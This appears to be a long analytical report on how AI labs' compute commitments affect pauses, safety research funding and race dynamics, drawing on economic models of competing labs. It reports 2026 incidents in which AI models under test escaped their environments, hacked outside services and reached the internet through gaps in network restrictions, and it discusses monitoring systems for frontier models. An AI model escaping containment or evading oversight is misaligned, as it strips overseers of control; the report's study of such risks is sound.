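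Small blocks of chips with slow networks should lose tenants first, and large modern clusters last. SpaceX's H200s will be an early test of how far owners have to cut rents. SpaceX is offering 50,000 of them, which Anthropic reportedly doesn't want, at about $5 per chip per hour from early 2027, compared with a recent market price of $6.53. At full use, the discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million a year. If it finds a tenant at that price, the chips won't be counted as idle. In the same months, Anthropic will be able to start giving notice on its larger contracts with SpaceX.

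## How capacity commitments bear on safety decisions

A compute contract fixes much of what a lab pays, but the lab still decides how to use its chips each day. It can use them to serve customers, train a stronger model or test its latest one, or it can stop a training run and leave them idle. The cost of each choice depends on the lab's contracts, whether it has too few chips or too many, and what its investors expect.

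### Fixed payments, scarce chips and spare chips

Fixed payments make delay dangerous for a lab that is short of cash. Suppose a lab owes $5 billion a month for compute, takes in $4 billion and has $6 billion in the bank, so its cash will last six months. In four months it plans to release a model that will raise its revenue to $6 billion a month. If extra safety testing delays the release by two months, the lab will have no cash left by the release date. A three-month delay would leave it unable to pay its bills. If it could hand back a fifth of its chips while it waited, it would break even and could keep testing without running out of money.

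The same lab could easily afford the delay if it had $60 billion in the bank. Anthropic is closer to that position, since its revenue and cash easily cover the payments due in the next year. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because its sales have stalled and it has not published its accounts.

When chips are scarce, safety work competes with customers for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's strongest models. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, monitoring a gigawatt of work would cost $2 billion a year. If waiting customers would pay $30 billion a year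 for a gigawatt, the lab would give up $6 billion a year in sales. If the chips would otherwise be idle, monitoring would cost the lab little more than the electricity.

Spare chips make it easier for a lab to do safety work, but the lab can also use them to build stronger models sooner. In Amodei's toy model, a lab with half the demand it planned for has $75 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, the lab's research would go 22 per cent faster, and 11 months of work would take nine. Safety researchers would have two months less to study the models along the way. The lab could give the extra chips to its safety researchers instead, but a lab with weak sales has a strong incentive to use them to build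 a better model.

A lab with too few chips has a reason to cut safety research and monitoring, while a lab with too many has enough for both but may reach dangerous capabilities earlier.

Investors also add pressure against delaying a release. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss the revenue conditions on its Broadcom notes, the higher interest could cost it up to $1.7 billion a year, on top of the lost sales.

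Shareholders have less formal power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that a single share, controlled by the founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Other shareholders can't vote down a pause, but they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Investors who bought shares after reading that will expect the releases to continue.

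### What an 11-day pause would cost Anthropic

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for the year from October 2026, or about $191 million a day. If it stopped all research and internal work for 11 days, and that work uses two-thirds of its capacity, the pause would affect about $1.4 billion of the $2.1 billion in compute that it would have to pay for anyway. The two-thirds is a guess. Gan counts at least 73 per cent of compute spending as going to uses other than serving paying customers, but that share includes free users, who would keep their access.

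Anthropic would not necessarily lose the whole $1.4 billion, because some of the chips could do other work.

| What happens during the 11 days | Paid-for research compute not covered by other use |
| --- | --- |
| All research chips sit idle | $1.4 billion |
| Half of the research continues | $0.7 billion |
| Half of the research chips serve customers, who pay what the chips cost | $0.7 billion |
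| Half of the research chips serve customers, who pay three times what the chips cost | none, with $0.7 billion left over |

The last row is plausible only if customers are already waiting. In April 2026, when Claude Code users were hitting their limits, Anthropic could have switched research chips to serving them almost immediately. A lab with unsold capacity has no waiting customers to use those chips. A shortage therefore lowers the cost of pausing research, but raises the cost of safety research and monitoring.

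Anthropic also owes the money whether or not it pauses, so the cost of pausing is whatever the chips would have produced, not the payments themselves. Suppose the next model would add a tenth to Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion. Releasing it 11 days late would cost about $205 million in sales. But if a rival released a better model during the delay and took 5 per cent of Anthropic's customers for a year, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion. For a short pause, the fear of losing customers to a rival can easily matter more than the compute bill.

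Contract terms matter more in a long pause. If Anthropic stopped research for a year, about $47 billion of paid-for compute would be affected. Once it can leave its SpaceX contracts in 2027, giving notice at the start of such a pause would save about $28 billion. Anthropic would then need new capacity to restart at full speed, and finding it could take another year or more. None of its reported contracts has a notice period short enough to save money in an 11-day pause.

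### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice held back training in 2026 despite its capacity commitments. In July, models it was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued.

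OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training and evaluation jobs for its upcoming model, Astra, had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. While secure capacity was scarce, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports. The pause ended on 1 October.

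Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. When OpenAI resumed training, it cut its strongest models off from the internet altogether.

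The pauses show that a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments can still stop its most valuable research for a week or two. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a safeguard threatened its income. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the September pause covered only internal research and that ChatGPT and the developer service kept running. The first pause also followed a hack that had already embarrassed the company. OpenAI's decision to drop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because cancelling a launch means giving up sales as well as research time.

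Anthropic maintained in August that it did not need a pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It also cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

But Anthropic has accepted delays too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company put off the first stage of training a new flagship model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft. The delay protected Anthropic's own property as well as the public, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice for safety alone. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training after its models reached outside computer systems during tests. 北京商报 adds that the company moved about 150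 product engineers to security and reliability work, a sacrifice of product development rather than compute.

These examples probably make the labs look more careful than they are, because outsiders seldom hear about the pauses a lab considers and rejects.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of stronger models. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were not good enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company replaced it with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside reviews in certain cases, and recommendations for the whole industry.

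Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is that if a careful lab stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new policy doesn't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a strong, less careful rival and no significant lead. The post predicts that Anthropic will go ahead in that case if it thinks its own safeguards are sufficiently better.

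Kaplan gave competition as the reason for Anthropic's February decision. Compute commitments are another possible explanation, because Anthropic raised $30 billion that month and has since promised to spend hundreds of billions, but the dates don't fit very well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic finalised its $110 billion contract with Amazon in April and made its first SpaceX agreement in May, so neither contract can have forced the decision. Anthropic may already have expected to sign contracts on that scale, however, and a promise to pause could have put off lenders and investors.

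Anthropic's warning to investors that its safeguards could slow it down doesn't show that it plans to weaken them, because a company selling shares has to disclose such risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to pay for safety to look as much like a normal company as possible.

None of the decisions described here is documented as a case of a lab dropping a safeguard because it had chips to pay for. There is better evidence that compute shortages affect launches. OpenAI scaled back Sora to free compute, and Meta held back Muse outside North America partly because the model needed so much of it. Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic limited Mythos because it lacked compute is harder to check, since a lab worried about the model's dangers would have limited it in the same way.

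### How much compute safety research gets

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, and that the team never came close to getting the promised 20 per cent.

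This is the clearest example of safety research losing out in a competition for chips, although shortage may not have been the only reason for the refusals. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because the industry grows so fast that a share of today's compute soon becomes a small share of the total. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 20 per cent of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of what it had two years later. The promise was larger if the compute OpenAI had "secured" included chips on order.

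*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports that about 6 per cent of the company's AI research compute went to safety work in one week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

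One week is a small sample, and compute is a poor measure of some safety work. Anthropic points out in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that some of this research depends more on people than on chips. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in its draft prospectus Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but did not say how much the company spends on it.

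If research gets two-thirds of the coming year's $69.8 billion, and safety work keeps a 6 per cent share of the research money, safety will get about $2.8 billion of compute. The $1.4 billion affected by an 11-day pause would pay for half a year of that safety compute. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for labs to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use.

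### Who should give up chips for safety

To do more safety research with the chips it has, a lab must take chips away from serving customers or from research on stronger models. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this choice over the 18 months between AI being able to automate coding and AI surpassing the top human experts. At the start, the lab uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers.

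In the model, halving the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research delays the finish by only 4.1 months. This result depends mainly on three assumptions. Capability advances at a pace proportional to √(*xK*), where *x* is the research share and *K* is the lab's total compute. The pace also speeds up as AI gets better at research, and total compute doubles every six months.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month in proportion to ½ + ½√(*s* / 5%), where *s* is the share of compute used for safety. At the starting share of 5 per cent, half of the learning does not depend on that compute. Doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth.

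The chance of a catastrophe, which here means humans losing control of AI for good, is then

monthly danger = (*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*).

The term *h* is the danger from each additional month that a model of a given strength exists, and *k* is the danger from each further step in capability. Slower research adds months of *h* but also allows more time for *S* to grow. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later danger.

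A hypothetical regulator then divides the compute to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service they would have received during the period, and no milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

| How the lab divides its compute | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
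| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up chips at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Research gives up chips, if customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give up most at the start | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate by Gan. The rule in the last row cuts a starting risk of 25 per cent to about 14 per cent.

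At the allocation in the second row, moving a further percentage point of compute to safety reduces the total danger by 25 per cent more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Taking it from research also delays the finish by about three days, so research releases its chips to customers later. If customers could use all those chips at once, they would lose 68 per cent more service through this delay than if they gave up the point directly. Taking the chips from customers would then sacrifice less service for the same reduction in danger. If customers had no use for more chips, the delay would do less harm than cutting their service, and research should give up the chips.

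The result depends on how much of the compute research already has. Under Gan's formula, taking one percentage point from research slows it by 1 per cent when research has half of the compute, but by only 0.7 per cent when it has 73 per cent. Above 64 per cent, the chips should come from research even if customers could use every chip that research released later. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety by slowing capability research, not by rationing customers further. The 73 per cent figure for Anthropic includes free users and internal use, so its real research share may be below 64 per cent. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, and for a lab like that the choice depends on whether customers could use the chips.

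A lab that has overbuilt, with more chips than its customers want, resembles the case in which research should slow down and compute should go to safety. But it has a commercial incentive to use the spare chips to build a stronger model and win customers with it.

Gan's answer depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value faster than he assumes, the lab should take chips from research in both cases, and if it loses value more slowly, the lab should take them from customers instead. He takes the amount of compute as given and studies a regulated lab with no profit motive, so his model can't show whether large orders lead labs to neglect safety. The model also leaves out how a rival would respond.

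The advice to do safety research early is more robust. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, and customers lose less from the research when there is still little compute and the models are weaker. Gan finds that the advice holds unless safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. Long lead times make the advice harder to follow. A lab that decides in January to put a third of its compute into safety can't buy the extra chips in time, so it has to take them from customers or other researchers. If it had ordered too many chips two years earlier, it could start at once.

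## Cutting safeguards because of a forecast about rivals

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to skip three months of safety tests on a new model. Skipping them gains the lab $100 billion if those months decide the race with its rivals, and nothing otherwise. It also adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident that costs $1,000 billion, an average loss of $20 billion. Skipping the tests therefore pays only if the three months have a more than 20 per cent chance of deciding the race.

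The lab estimates that chance at 30 per cent from its rivals' announced computing capacity. Skipping the tests then gains $10 billion on average, so the lab skips them. But companies often build less than they announce, and the rivals turn out to have built only half of what they announced. If the chance falls in proportion, to 15 per cent, skipping the tests loses $5 billion on average.

This assumes that the lab pays for the whole accident. If $800 billion of the loss falls on other people, the lab counts only $200 billion and skips the tests whenever the chance exceeds 4 per cent. It would then skip them at either 15 or 30 per cent, so a better forecast wouldn't lead it to run them. For society the threshold is above 20 per cent, because part of the lab's gain comes out of its rivals' profits. If $60 billion of the gain comes from rivals, the remaining $40 billion justifies the risk only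 when the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

The lab could also start testing while it waits for news of what its rivals have built. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to have built everything or half. Skipping the tests now gains $2.5 billion on average. If the lab instead learns the truth after a month, and drops the remaining tests only if the rivals have built everything, it gains an average of $3.3 billion. If the news takes two months, the average gain falls to $1.7 billion. Both figures for waiting assume that the benefit and the risk of skipping shrink evenly as testing proceeds. On these numbers, the lab should wait if it will know within six weeks. Satellite images can reveal an unfinished building that quickly, but they can't show how far a rival has got with its next model.

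### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

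Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

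The formulas for the three levels of information give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enmity (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) | 0 | 56% | 42% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to work out when cutting safety would help them. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to win, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close behind. In both rows, the risk is lowest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' strengths than for each to know only its own.

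When everyone knows both competitors' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If a rival's inflated announcements convince the leader that its lead is only 0.4, the risk rises to 60 per cent, the same as if the lead really were 0.4.

These results depend on the assumptions that the race happens once, that it has one winner, and that no team can see a rival cut safety and then respond.

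### When firms can see each other and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises.

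The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the paper summarises as a constant rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the pace of safety knowledge.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing isn't.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, both firms would rather go slowly, but a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead if the other keeps racing. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A forecast that a rival will race can cause the race, which will then make the forecast look right.

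*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development ends somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival had just stopped. In one example, those points come after about 1.9 and 3.5 units of development. Competition can therefore push development further than a single firm would take it, but only up to a limit.

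A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. If both firms think this is likely enough, they race until a disaster happens, even if both are willing to stop.

In both models, the firms lose everything they have if a disaster happens. A lab whose leaders consider disaster very unlikely would behave like the firms that always race.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs, with the same 18-month transition and 75 per cent risk as Gan's work on dividing a lab's compute. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 per cent. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

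Delay gives safety research more time. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's values this comes to 8.25 per cent a month. A common rule for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint value, would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. The other half a point arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

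| | Capability research, share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows down and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the common rule would. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their compute for research. His model therefore shows how strong the contest must be for labs to do that, but doesn't prove that competition makes them race. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The labs in his model choose their research shares once and can't react later, which suits a decision made years ahead better than one about next month's tests.

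### Slow detection and slow response

A firm can secretly develop a stronger model before releasing anything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if rivals see a model only after a lag *L*, a firm that breaks the pace can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before they notice. When the danger is between the two boundaries, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the danger. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, it is about 0.09 units of time at a constant danger of 0.6, and about 0.61, or seven times as long, at a danger of 0.9. Firms facing a more dangerous technology lose more from starting a race, so they can keep pacing while knowing less about each other.

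Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can speed up as soon as it catches its rival breaking an agreement. A lab that is short of chips can't do this. If it takes three months to discover the breach and two years to get more chips, its full response takes 27 months. A rival that knows this has more to gain by breaking the agreement, and the lab has more reason to race before it has any evidence of a breach.

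A lab with spare chips can respond to rivals much sooner, so it can keep testing while it watches what they do. It could also divert chips from customers, though it would lose sales. Ordering more chips than it expects to need can therefore protect a safeguard, if the lab holds the extra capacity in reserve and doesn't use it to race.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Jared Kaplan defended dropping Anthropic's promise to pause by arguing that competitors would press ahead. That argument can also be applied to orders for compute. A cautious lab that buys too little will train weaker models, lose customers and have less influence over industry standards, leaving less careful labs to shape the technology.

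Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful lab leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does. The careful lab has a 50 per cent chance of leading if it places a large order for computing capacity and a 10 per cent chance if it places a small one. The average risk is 15 per cent with the large order and 19 per cent with the small one, so the large order is safer unless it speeds up the race enough to add more than four percentage points to the risk.

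But the careful lab may have to cut its tests to keep up. If that raises its risk to 18 per cent, the average risk with the large order is also 19 per cent, and the order has made nobody safer. The argument holds only if the lab stays more careful than its rivals under the same pressure.

The formal models mostly assume that it won't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and no information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33 per cent, because every team responds to competition in the same way. In Gan's three-lab model, restraint by one lab reduces the risk even though the others keep racing. But small acts of restraint can backfire in Gan's model, because rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep without winning it.

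*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) supports the argument better. Its competitors are two countries, and the follower is six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 per cent, because the cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start while safety research continues, the chance falls to 29 per cent. This reduction assumes the danger ends when the leader finishes. If the follower's programme also stays dangerous until it finishes, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

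A lab with a comfortable lead has a good case for slowing down early, but slowing down alone may achieve little if its rivals are about to catch up. The argument for staying at the frontier is also a better reason to place a large order for computing capacity than to drop safety tests, because the lab can decide about the tests when the model is ready.

### What labs should tell one another

The models seem to lead to different conclusions about whether labs should share information. Armstrong and colleagues find that sharing can increase the danger, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* recommends revealing internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the lab.

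A team that chooses its safety level only once can respond to news of a close race only by cutting safety, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can use news of a rival's speed to check that it is keeping to an agreed pace. Evidence that a rival has slowed down is therefore more useful than a ranking of who is ahead. Correcting an exaggerated figure can also help without any agreement, as satellite photographs did with the missile gap. In the example of the skipped tests, showing the lab that its rivals had built only half their capacity would have been enough to stop it from skipping them.

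Faster detection isn't always better, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that distrust each other could agree to stop on a certain date. But if each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together works if detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, but fails if it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3. If detection is faster than that, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow.

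Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace set by their common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors who had not agreed to the rule.

### Agreements that run out

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

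In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to pause capability research and continue safety research. Each scores 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes capability research and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, both race and each scores 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because the average score from cheating is then no higher than the 2.5 from complying.

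Inspectors have less time to find a secret programme the later it starts. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a later programme catches up with the frozen leader sooner. Inspectors then need a higher detection rate, which costs more. With Gan's figures, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed, per month | Will both countries pay? |
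| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation can last 18.9 months. After that, the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, and cooperation becomes too expensive. The limit falls to 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. It rises to 31.8 months if the cost of inspection is halved, while doubling that cost prevents any agreement. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation can last 25.5 months.

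Gan chose the scores and inspection costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it's discouraging for labs as evenly matched as OpenAI and Anthropic. Between equals, cooperation lasts 12.4 months if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, and no agreement can start if six months is enough.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

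In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and that an international authority could track compute and energy use.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would not cross until their ability to monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that this progress could outpace improvements in monitoring. He did not say where the first limit should be.

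Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers could raise those limits as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind. The three-lab model supports this reasoning, because most of the pressure to race in that model comes from the fear of finishing later than a rival.

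The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI also wanted to use other evaluations, and it published its own progress on perplexity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

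Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objections are serious if perplexity is used as a binding limit. A lab could keep its model from getting better at predicting text while using reinforcement learning to make it much better at writing software or planning, and rivals would still see the lab as complying. Perplexity is more useful as one of several published figures, because even an incomplete measure gives competitors a better basis for their forecasts than rumours.

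The labs already have one common agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* notes that Donald Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Gan points out that it doesn't limit speed. In his model, even if audits led every lab to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, labs that kept racing would still face a 54 per cent risk, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also slowed them down.

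### Chips that arrive during a pause

Chips ordered before a pause keep arriving during it, which makes agreements harder to sustain. Suppose the two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* stop ordering chips on the day they sign. If earlier orders keep compute growing at the usual rate for 18 months and it then stays level, the catch-up time settles at about 8.3 months, according to Gan's equation for the follower's progress. That is above the 6.9 months the agreement needs, so the agreement could last. If deliveries continue for two years, the catch-up time falls to about 6.6 months, and the agreement fails before the deliveries end.

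A limit on capability alone, such as OpenAI's, wouldn't stop chip deliveries, so the longer labs waited at the limit, the more compute each would have for exceeding it. But compute on order can also deter cheating, because a lab that expects new chips next month can respond to a rival's breach sooner than one that hasn't ordered any.

Labs would also have to keep paying for the chips. As long as the chips sat idle, labs would be tempted to restart training, especially if they had no customers waiting to use them. Inspectors couldn't detect a restart by counting chips, because a lab can switch them from serving customers to training without moving any hardware.

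Giving up capacity helps only if nobody outside the agreement takes it. If Anthropic ended its SpaceX contracts in 2027, for example, SpaceX could use the chips to train its own models. An agreement that covered Anthropic but not SpaceX might only move the research from Anthropic to SpaceX.
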